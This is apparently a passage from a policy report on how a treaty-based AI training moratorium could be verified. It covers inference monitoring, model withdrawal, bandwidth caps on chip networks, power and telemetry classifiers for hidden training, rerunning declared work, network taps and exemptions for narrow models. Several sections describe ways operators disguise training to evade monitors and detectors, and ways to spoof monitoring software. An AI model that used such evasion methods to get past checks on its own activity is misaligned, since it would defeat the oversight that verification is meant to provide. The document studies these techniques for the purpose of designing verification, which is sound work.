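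He ranks monitoring the content of inference second in that group. A program reads a model's inputs and outputs and flags work on forbidden research. Companies already do something like this to catch users who want help with biological weapons, and OpenAI reports that it monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's trajectories in full, including its written reasoning. Under a treaty, inspectors would need some assurance that the monitoring was running and had not been tampered with, and providing it could expose private conversations and trade secrets to a foreign government. Volume is also a problem. If a service gives a billion answers a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in ten thousand, somebody has to deal with 100,000 false alarms every day. A careful user could also split a research project into small questions that each look harmless. Scher and colleagues expected such monitoring to become harder,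 and perhaps impossible, as models improved.

Withdrawing the strongest models is simpler, and the US government has done it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline, and they stayed offline until 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice. The episode is good evidence that a government can quickly halt deployment within its own borders, at least when a single company holds the models' weights.

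Withdrawing a model, however, takes it away from customers who have built products on it as well as from anyone who might misuse it. Those customers will prepare for the next interruption by moving to open-weight models, which no government can withdraw. Holding a model back before anyone depends on it is less disruptive. Anthropic did this voluntarily in November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, puts the delay to its next model at six weeks. But neither kind of restriction necessarily stops a company's own staff from using the model, and they are the users who matter most for AI research.

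A limit on internal research use would directly target today's models. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in their own AI research. He calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days, a period that could grow over time according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Outsiders could check compliance only if they had access inside the company, where Amodei's plan would already place evaluators.

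The wait might not achieve much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because several generations of models would each have to go through one, but they are far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing. Gould and Bostock attribute this to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

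A moratorium would leave no new frontier models to hold back, but the old ones would remain in use, and Gould and Bostock's explanation suggests that they could keep research going at a good pace. Amodei's proposal would therefore have to become a ban, lasting as long as the moratorium, on using any existing model to improve general-purpose training. Companies' research staff would lose some uses of their most productive tool, while ordinary customers would notice little. This seems better than withdrawing the models from everyone.

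Such a ban would be easiest to enforce at large companies, where inspectors could read the records of what the agents had done, and much weaker elsewhere. Scher cites a study that found developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at scale. A hidden group could use today's models to produce many promising ideas, but finding out which ones work would probably require a cluster large enough to attract attention.

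## Can limits on chip networks allow inference and block training?

Inspectors could find out what a data centre is doing by reading its code and records, but few companies would want to show those to a foreign government. Limiting the network between chips might make much of this inspection unnecessary. Machines send each other far more data during a large training run than during inference, so a slow enough network would let a company keep serving customers with its existing models but make training a new frontier model impractically slow. Inspectors would check the cables and switches and wouldn't have to see the models.

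### Why training needs faster links

A node is a group of chips with very fast links between them, usually large enough to hold a complete copy of a model. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry each second.

To finish a training run in months instead of centuries, developers put copies of the model on many nodes and give each copy different text. Each node processes its text and calculates a gradient, which is a list of adjustments, one for each of the model's weights. The nodes then average their gradients, so every copy gets the same update, based on all the text. In standard training, they do this at every step, or once every few seconds.

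Inference involves no such exchange between copies. A node receives a question and sends back an answer, whatever the other nodes are doing.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. If each number in the gradient takes two bytes, the whole gradient comes to:

671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.34 TB

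A node has to send and receive that much at every step. With steps of ten seconds, this is roughly 10¹¹ bytes a second in each direction. For inference, they assume that each chip handles up to 10,000 tokens a second and that a token takes two bytes. A node of 72 chips then needs:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second

Training therefore needs about 100,000 times as much bandwidth as inference. If inspectors capped the links between nodes at 1 MB (10⁶ bytes) a second, one exchange of gradients would take 1.34 million seconds, or about 15 days. A run of only a thousand steps would take more than 40 years. The same cap would reduce the inference node's output by at most about 30%, and not at all if its chips ran somewhat below the assumed speed.

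### From the "fixed set" to a switch

The idea comes from a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues for a "fixed set" of chips. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it, a chip would communicate at high speed only with preauthorised chips in the same group, or pod. No chip has this restriction yet, and building it into new chips would not restrict the ones companies already own.

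In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose limiting the network equipment instead of the chips, so that inspectors could add the limit to existing data centres. They suggest pods of 128 H100s with normal links inside. Each pod would connect to the outside through a physical switch with two settings, for instance 400 Gbit/s and 1 Mbit/s (125 kB/s). Cameras and occasional visits would confirm the position of the switch. Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody had added a hidden link, and Scher and Thiergart mention enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They think all this could be ready in less than two years.

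They base their cap on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights. They calculate that standard training on 128-chip pods needs 131 GB/s in each direction, while inference needs about 85 kB/s, some 1.5 million times less. But they assume that a developer could narrow this gap by exchanging gradients 100 times less often and compressing them 100-fold, which would reduce the training requirement to 13.1 MB/s. A cap of 125 kB/s would slow even that run about a hundredfold. The cap in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's example is eight times as high and would slow it only thirteenfold.

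Scher and Thiergart also consider runs in which each pod holds a few of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next pod. Under their cap, such a run would process 12.5 tokens a second. Better compression might raise that to 1,250, but Meta trained Llama at about 2.6 million.

A permanent cap would make the pods unusable, because loading the Llama model through it would take 75 days. The switch would therefore have to lift the cap periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours, and somebody would have to check what passed through. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server the inspectors trust, which would confirm that they belong to an approved model.

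Limits on chip networks are easy to reverse. That helps if governments later agree that larger training runs are safe, but a government that abandons the agreement could also restore its training network quickly. Scher and Thiergart accept this weakness and point out that few verification methods would remain effective through years of open defiance.

### The 2026 prototype

In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a small working version, built under Scher's supervision. They used two nodes with two Nvidia A100 chips each, which are older and slower than the H100. A program on each node measured the data going in and out, and a separate server raised an alarm if there was too much.

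The examples of forbidden work were fine-tuning runs on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and on a smaller mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Both runs sent an average of 2 to 3 GB/s between the nodes. Answering text questions with a 70-billion-weight Llama model took about 10 kB/s, at least 200,000 times less. Image generation used the most bandwidth of the permitted uses, with peaks near 700 kB/s. Generating short videos used less because the chips took so long to compute each one.

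They then tried DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow networks. Each node trains its own copy of the model for many steps, 500 in this test, before the nodes combine their changes. The total data sent fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s, which easily set off the alarm.

This is encouraging evidence for the principle, but the test used only four chips and small models, so it is weak evidence about commercial data centres, where one copy of a model may occupy dozens of chips. The test also didn't cover the experiments that take up much of an AI company's computing time. A more serious weakness is that the monitoring software ran on the inspected party's own machines, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin say makes it "trivially spoofable". They see this version as a way to build confidence within one country. A treaty would need separate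 hardware that both sides could trust, and they report that another group, Amodo, has already built a bandwidth limiter with dedicated network processors.

The alarm settings may also be too strict for some permitted work. One alarm goes off at 2 GB in an hour, but an image service that stayed at its 700 kB/s peak would send 2.5 GB. That peak came from only one request every two seconds, so a busy commercial service would probably exceed the 1 MB/s cap as well. Scher and Thiergart propose reserving many pods for text only and watching the others more closely.

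### What else would a cap get in the way of?

Estimates of the bandwidth that text inference needs vary widely. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates about 20 kB/s for a rack equivalent to 100 H100s, based on the number of tokens Google processes. nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* calculates 96 MB/s for a unit of 256 chips, which is 96 times the cap of 1 MB/s.

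Most of that higher figure comes from the labels sent with the tokens. Services that stream their answers commonly send each token inside a label of more than 200 characters, so nacicankaya allows 250 bytes per token. At two bytes per token, the same 385,000 tokens a second would need only 0.77 MB/s. Operators could keep traffic low by adding the labels after the tokens leave the pod. A cap of 1 MB/s therefore looks workable for text, but Scher and Thiergart's 125 kB/s may already be too low for the fastest current chips unless operators also compress the tokens.

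Large models cause another difficulty, because a single copy may need fast links across many machines. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that frontier inference has usually needed such links, although newer designs depend on them less. DeepSeek, for instance, has used 4 eight-chip servers to read prompts and 18 to write answers. Those 18 servers have 144 chips in total, too many for a 128-chip pod.

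Network limits could hinder ordinary scientific computing more than inference. Weather simulations, like AI training, pass data between machines at every step, and the MIRI draft's rules on large clusters cover supercomputers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test scientific workloads, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published analysis of a limit that would stop frontier training without affecting legitimate supercomputing. Supercomputers would probably need to keep their fast networks and be subject to some other form of inspection.

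### Training that communicates less

Companies want to reduce the network traffic that training needs so that they can combine data centres in different places and keep a run going when some of the chips fail. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-weight model at Google with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. It averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1 for a model trained in the normal way. Results were similar with up to 9 billion weights.

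Larger runs have followed the same approach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-weight model trained across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Those links were at least 250 times as fast as the 1 MB/s cap, so the cap would still have been a serious obstacle. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections. The model was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of its size. Its training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost half of the MIRI draft's upper limit, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

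Ordinary internet connections are still faster than the proposed caps. Rahman cites an average American upload speed of 57 Mbit/s, or about 7 MB/s. In Rahman's model, the hardware for a distributed run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $31 million if the sites have 100 Mbit/s connections. At 10 Mbit/s, which is close to Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap, it costs $2.8 billion. This suggests that a strict cap would be a deterrent. But Rahman modelled small nodes, within the MIRI draft's threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents, and extrapolated from experiments with much smaller AI models, so the costs could be quite different for the larger pods in a data centre.

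A cap also works only on machines that inspectors know about. Rahman considers limits on internet speed impractical for undeclared sites, because governments would have to slow down everyone else's connections too. Chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections are better ways to find undeclared sites.

Opinions differ on how long caps would remain useful. Al Ramiah and colleagues expected modest benefits in the near term and called the long-term value of fixed sets "increasingly questionable". Scher and Thiergart thought it unlikely that training would ever need as little bandwidth as inference. Training runs in 2026 have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Negotiators could respond by lowering the cap, but only until it began to interfere with inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* finds no basic reason why training must always need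 more communication than inference, and warns that AI systems capable of inventing better algorithms could remove the difference. Today's models already do part of AI research, so a cap would need regular testing against the newest methods, and relying on it alone would be risky.

### Reinforcement learning

The arithmetic for DeepSeek-R1 applies to pre-training, in which every node continuously trains the model on text. Reinforcement learning differs because generating the model's attempts at problems is inference, and can be done on separate nodes with little traffic between them.

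The share of computation that goes to inference depends on what fraction of attempts the developer learns from. Learning from an attempt takes about three times as much computation as generating it. If the developer learns from every attempt, generation makes up a quarter of the computation. If the developer learns from only one attempt in ten, the share rises to about 77%. The MIRI draft counts all of this as training, but in the second case most of it would look like inference to an inspector who measured only bandwidth.

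The cap would still hinder reinforcement learning somewhat, because the nodes that generate attempts periodically need the updated weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights is 200 GB, which would take more than two days to send over a 1 MB/s link. Developers normally update the weights on these nodes every few minutes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* nevertheless concludes that training can tolerate much slower updates, and that limits on communication alone might barely slow reinforcement learning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this and leave the question open.

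This is a large gap in any moratorium that leaves strong models in use. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about synthetic data, meaning text generated by one model and used to train another. If most of the computation in training went to producing that text, it would again be inference, which the cap is designed to allow.

Inspectors could also check what the chips are computing. A network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints traffic, would let them recompute a sample of answers and check whether the declared model produced them. nacicankaya estimates that taps at a data centre's outer connections would cost less than 0.01% as much as the facility. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets demanding standards for such checks. Inspectors would have to account for more than 95% of all computation, erase the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute answers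 so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry anything else. No prototype had met any of these standards when the essay appeared, though its author later became more optimistic about the first and third.

Training only a small share of a model's weights is another borderline case. Developers often adapt models this way, using a method called LoRA, because it needs less memory. It also shrinks the gradients in proportion to the share of weights trained. If a developer trained 1% of the weights of the 671-billion-weight model, an exchange under the 1 MB/s cap would take under four hours instead of 15 days. Much of this work is routine adaptation that a moratorium would probably allow anyway. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say researchers still need to find out whether similar methods could work for pre-training, where they would be a much greater concern.

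### Training inside a single pod

A cap on the links between pods has no effect on a training run that fits inside a single pod. How much this matters depends on the size of the pod and the limit inspectors are trying to enforce. The times below assume that chips achieve half their peak speed, as in the MIRI draft's calculation. The H100 times assume 8-bit arithmetic, while the last row uses Rahman's 16-bit figure for a pod of Google's TPU v5p chips.

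| Pod | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 H100s | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 128 H100s | 9 days | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 8,960 TPU v5p chips | 14 hours | 6 days | 8 weeks |

With 128-chip pods, a cap on traffic between pods could help enforce a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, where the Sanders bill's pause would begin. It could not enforce the MIRI draft's limits, because one pod could exceed the post-training ceiling in nine days and reach the banned tier in three months without sending gradients to any other pod. Google's pods would not work under either limit unless inspectors also restricted the links inside them, because, as nacicankaya notes, a whole frontier training run could take place within one pod.

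Smaller pods would solve much of this problem. If each pod had sixteen chips, a large data centre would be little more useful for pre-training than a collection of the small clusters that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. But sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, slightly too little for a 671-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight. The model would fit at one byte per weight, though with less memory left for serving many users at once. Scher and Thiergart think about ten chips can run some of the best models of 2024, but that pods of around 128 are much more efficient. They found little public data on large inference clusters, so it is hard to say how much more a company would pay to serve its customers from the smaller pods.

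## How reliably can outside measurements reveal hidden training?

Training inside a single pod and much of reinforcement learning could escape a cap on chip networks, so inspectors might also measure the chips' current and heat, which follow different patterns when chips train a model than when they answer questions. Between June and November 2026, researchers published four experiments on whether such measurements can reveal undeclared training.

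### What training looks like from outside

In a large training run, all the chips alternate between computing, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging gradients, which draws less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) takes typical figures from earlier measurements: the cycle repeats about once a second, computing takes up 55 to 80% of it, and power drops by roughly 30% during the exchange. Because thousands of chips do this in sync, the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them.

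The power draw of a service that answers users fluctuates, sometimes more than in training, but without training's steady rhythm. Requests arrive at irregular times and need answers of different lengths, so the mix of work on each chip changes at every step.

Training and inference differ at the level of a single chip too. Training takes about three times as much energy per token, in line with the extra computation. Power also dips briefly at the end of each training step, when the chip updates the weights, because memory speed limits this work more than arithmetic speed does.

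None of these signs proves that a chip is training. Some scientific programs also have a regular cycle.

### Readings from the chips themselves

Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and how busy they are. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics card to Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip. They recorded 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to detect whether a chip was being used for training in a given 30-second window.

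The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Five-second windows worked almost as well. On undisguised work, accuracy stayed above 99% even for chip models that weren't in the classifier's examples.

Rahman and Tajdari disguised almost half of the training runs as something else. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and then refitted the classifier to catch them. Once refitted on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught it every time. New disguises were harder to catch, especially in the last round, when the evader could study how the classifier worked. The existing classifier missed up to 94% of the disguised training in that round. After it was refitted on some of that round's disguises, it caught between 43% and 87% of the others.

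Training on several chips was much harder to hide. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, even when the disguise was new. Multi-chip training matters more for a moratorium because a frontier run needs thousands of chips, but the largest test used only eight.

The main weakness is that the operator's own software reads these values and could report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and protected monitoring software, and this hardware protection does not exist yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are wary of relying on security features inside chips in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), because individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken those of leading companies. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after a chip is made, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.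 Independent attempts to defeat the classifier would be valuable, because Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty needs a way to tell inference from training.

### A probe on the power cable

A separate probe can measure the current going into a chip, so an inspector doesn't have to rely on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer version of the H100, and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models excluded from its training data.

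They also made 680 recordings of training in four disguises. To test each disguise, they gave the classifier examples of only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training in three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% in the hardest one. An extra rule that checks for the dip during weight updates raised this to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule so that it raised no false alarms on their own ordinary recordings, so it might do worse on the greater variety of work in a commercial data centre.

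The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69%, so a run that normally takes three months would take between four and ten. The delay would cost money and give inspectors more time to find the run.

This experiment used a single chip, but inspectors at a large site might need thousands of probes, each protected against tampering. The recordings could also reveal more than the type of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and to reconstruct users' text. A company would have good reason to object if a foreign inspector took such recordings home.

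### One meter for the whole site

A meter on the site's main power supply would be far less intrusive. Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea in October using only simulated data, because companies don't share facility-scale measurements. Their program cuts a five-minute power record into short overlapping pieces and looks for a repeating pattern that continues from one piece to the next, even if it speeds up or slows down. Sonar analysts and gravitational-wave astronomers use similar methods to track faint tones.

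The program found at least 96% of undisguised training runs with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to 32%.

Most disguises did badly against this program, but the best one hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that adds up the evidence from successive windows. It caught 44% of these best-hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per honest run. Nearly all the runs it missed left so little evidence that watching for longer would not have helped. In training tests on a small language model, this disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, but nobody has measured the extra computation needed at frontier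 scale.

Kimpson and colleagues based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they made their own model of inference and have not checked it against a real service. Some permitted inference could have a steady rhythm like that of training, such as when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power draw for the grid could also weaken the signal, and inspectors would then need a second meter closer to the chips. The test does not cover training methods that lack a shared rhythm.

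Approved runs and post-training permitted under the MIRI draft can produce the same kind of beat as a forbidden run. The meter can't show how large a run is or whether it has approval, so it is most useful at sites that declare only inference.

### Checking the signal against declared work

A classifier that looks for signs of training may miss a disguise that nobody thought of. In November, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried looking for departures from declared work instead, which requires no examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will do, inspectors record its current during that work, and a program then flags any current that looks different from the recording.

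Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The program flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including those disguised in five different ways. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 training episodes hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. Some of these episodes lasted only about five seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

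That is the best result of the four experiments, but the false-alarm figure is weaker than it looks because the chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours and served users for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms while it was serving users, but such a short test can't rule out a rate of six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across ten thousand chips.

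The AI model was also tiny, with 168 million weights. A commercial service runs many models under changing load, and inspectors would need a reference recording of every kind of work. When Kimpson used short references from single days, the program flagged 29% of the same work on other days, so one day's recording isn't enough. A company that often updates its models would probably need repeated visits.

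A faulty reference can make the program miss hidden training as well as raise false alarms. With one badly assembled reference, the program missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so inspectors would have had no sign of the problem. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and sometimes run known training on the chip to check that the alarm works. Even then, an alarm shows only that the work is undeclared, since undeclared non-AI computing set it off 99.8% of the time.

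### Why most alarms could be false

Training made up 62% of the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's data. At a site that serves users under a moratorium, there should be almost none, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose that one 30-second window in 1,000 is training. With a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, 100,000 windows would give:

training windows flagged: 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99

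other windows flagged: 99,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,057

share of alarms that are false: 3,057 ÷ (3,057 + 99) ≈ 97%

A site with ten thousand chips produces 28.8 million such windows a day, so inspectors would face about 880,000 false alarms daily.

Longer observation can greatly reduce false alarms. If inspectors responded only to three flagged windows in a row, and the classifier's errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.003% (0.0306³), while the detection rate would fall only to 97% (0.989³). If one three-window stretch in 1,000 were training, about 3% of alarms would be false, compared with 97% if inspectors responded to every flagged window.

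In practice, however, errors are correlated. If a weather simulation looks like training, the classifier may flag it all day. More observation won't correct the error, so someone has to investigate the program and add it to a list of known workloads.

Inspectors can also reduce false alarms by raising the probability of training that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier must report before it triggers an alarm. Suppose a stricter threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and still caught 90% of training windows. In the example above, about 10% of alarms would then be false. Inspectors would miss more individual windows, but a month-long run gives them 86,400 windows on every chip, so they can miss some and still detect the run. They could miss the whole run, however, if a disguise kept nearly every window below the threshold.

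Even a good day-long test leaves some doubt. If one site in 1,000 were training in secret with the best disguise, the facility meter would catch it 87% of the time but would also wrongly flag about one honest site in 1,000, so roughly half the alarms would be false. Inspectors should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

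### Can an electricity bill rule out hidden work?

Inspectors could also compare a site's total energy use with the work it declares. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that this is a weak check, because the energy needed for one operation varies so much. On an A100, it differed by a factor of about 25 across the operations measured, and by a factor of two even when the number format was fixed.

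Hidden work is measured here as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared number format. If inspectors know only the total energy used and that format, they can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of this capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because some formats run faster than others. This worst case may be impossible in practice, but Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity in a real test.

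Inspectors could lower the limit to 34% by rerunning the declared work and measuring its energy use. They would also need to know the chips' clock speed, which nobody has a deployable way to verify from outside. The limit falls to 5.9% with several more assumptions, including that the hidden work resembles one of two measured AI computations.

Kimpson and colleagues give no figure for a whole data centre. If the 5.9% figure also held for ten thousand H100s, an operator could hide the work of 590 chips. At their peak 16-bit speed, those chips would reach the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 20 days. Energy accounts could therefore expose an operator who diverted most of a large site to training, but they are too imprecise to enforce a limit that low.

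### Checking the content of the work

Physical signals are indirect evidence, and inspectors can get stronger evidence by checking the computation itself. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning part of the declared work. The operator keeps records, such as snapshots of the weights during a permitted training run or the prompts and answers of an AI service. Inspectors choose some of these records at random, repeat the computation that produced them on separate chips, and compare the results with the records.

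A fairly small sample can be enough to detect falsified records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if an operator had falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record with 96% probability (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. But the method depends on recognising a false record when it is checked, and Baker and colleagues note that researchers have run only limited experiments on records designed to pass the checks.

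Rerunning also cannot detect work the operator left out of its records. The network taps that the previous section introduced as a way to check inference could partly fill this gap. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, taps on every cable leaving the data centre calculate a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Inspectors receive only the hashes, but they can later challenge any of them. The operator must then send the original data to a secure facility, where a rerun shows whether the declared model would have produced that output. An operator could still train a model in secret but would have difficulty getting it out of the data centre.

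Nobody has built this system yet. It works only if the data has no other way out, so inspectors would also have to watch the building. A rerun also may not match the original exactly because of small rounding differences, so inspectors have to tolerate some mismatch, which leaves room for hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that up to 40 Mbit/s could leak from a site with 200,000 chips, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes answers exactly repeatable would reduce the leak, and DeepSeek has released such software for a large commercial model.

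Taps between the chips would give inspectors a more direct view of hidden training, but according to Baker and colleagues, the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary networking hardware. Inspectors would also need the traffic to be unencrypted or have the decryption keys.

### Secrecy and trust

Content checks put the operator's most valuable secrets at risk. The operator would have to store everything it might need to produce later, including users' conversations, and some of its code, weights and data would go to machines outside its control. To limit the exposure, Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster", for which the inspectors would supply and secure the chips while the operator would supervise their use and control what information leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart think infrastructure that both sides trust would be hard to achieve.

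The methods differ in what they expose and in whom each side has to trust:

| Method | What it could expose | Who or what must be trustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Little beyond how hard each chip works | The operator's chips and software, unless manufacturers add tamper-resistant counters |
| Current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp; Kimpson) | Possibly model designs, weights and user text | The probe, whoever holds the recordings and, for declared work, whoever made the reference |
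| Facility meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | The power draw of the whole site | The meter, plus inspections for power supplies that bypass it |
| Rerunning declared work (Baker and colleagues) | Code, weights and user data, if the secure facility leaks | The secure facility and its staff |
| Network taps (Cankaya and colleagues) | Only hashes at first; after a challenge, the same as rerunning | Physical monitoring of the site and, after a challenge, the secure facility |

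The tap design shows that two rivals don't always need a device they both trust. Each side supplies some of the components, and passive optical splitters let it check what the other side's components send. Neither side can use the splitters to interfere with the other's equipment. This avoids having to prove that a complicated chip contains no hidden functions, but both sides still have to trust the secure facility used for reruns.

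A moratorium could use the less intrusive methods first. Inspectors could meter the sites that declare only inference, and rerun work there only after repeated alarms. Sites with approval to train would need content checks from the start, because meter readings can't distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one. This approach would keep most companies' secrets out of the shared facility, but inspectors would need reliable meters and the right to follow up an alarm quickly, including at military sites. None of these methods can find a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

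## How could narrow and scientific AI be exempted?

An inspector who finds a training run still has to decide whether it is allowed. A hospital that trains a model to read X-rays uses the same kind of chips as a company that trains a chatbot. Most proposals for a moratorium would let the hospital continue, but that exemption requires a legal definition of narrow AI.

Narrow AI usually means a system built for one task or field, such as predicting protein shapes or forecasting the weather. This definition is weak as law because it depends on what the developer intended, while a moratorium is meant to limit what models can do. The definition matters only for models large enough to reach the moratorium's limits, and many narrow models are small.

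### How often would a narrow model need an exemption?

The MIRI draft's limits apply to protein models and chatbots alike, but training runs below 10²² FLOP don't need approval. RoseTTAFold, an open-source program that does the same job as Google DeepMind's protein-folding model AlphaFold, took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023). Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in under seven hours. Some image models also fall below the threshold, such as LVM-3B, which *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) puts at 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

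The largest biological models are well above this. Many are protein or DNA "language models", trained to predict biological sequences much as chatbots are trained to predict text. The research group Epoch AI catalogued nearly a hundred sequence models, and its *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that more than a dozen were within a factor of ten of 10²³ FLOP. All of those would fall in the MIRI draft's monitored tier.

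Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion weights, would be over the draft's upper limit. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* gives its training compute as 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule of thumb confirms this, using the 9.3 trillion nucleotides (letters of DNA) of training data reported in *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025):

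6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The Center for Health Security describes Evo 2 as double the size of ESM3 Large, a commercial protein model. If "size" refers to training computation, ESM3 took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Specialised models such as AlphaFold need less. Epoch AI finds that the top specialised models use about a tenth as much computation as the top protein language models.

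| Model | Field | Training compute (FLOP) | Position under the MIRI draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoseTTAFold | Protein structure | At most 3.7 × 10²⁰ | No approval needed |
| LVM-3B | Images | 7.6 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| ESM2-15B, ProtT5-XXL, Nucleotide Transformer | Proteins and DNA | 10²² or more | Monitored |
| Largest specialised protein models (AlphaFold's category) | Protein structure and function | Roughly 10²³, a tenth of ESM3 | Monitored |
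| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10²³ | Monitored |
| ESM3 Large | Proteins | About 1.1 × 10²⁴, inferred | Just over the limit |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |

It is harder to say how many weather and driving models would need permission without comparable figures for them. Scher and colleagues name self-driving vehicles among the activities that could be exempted, so they presumably expect some driving models to exceed the limits.

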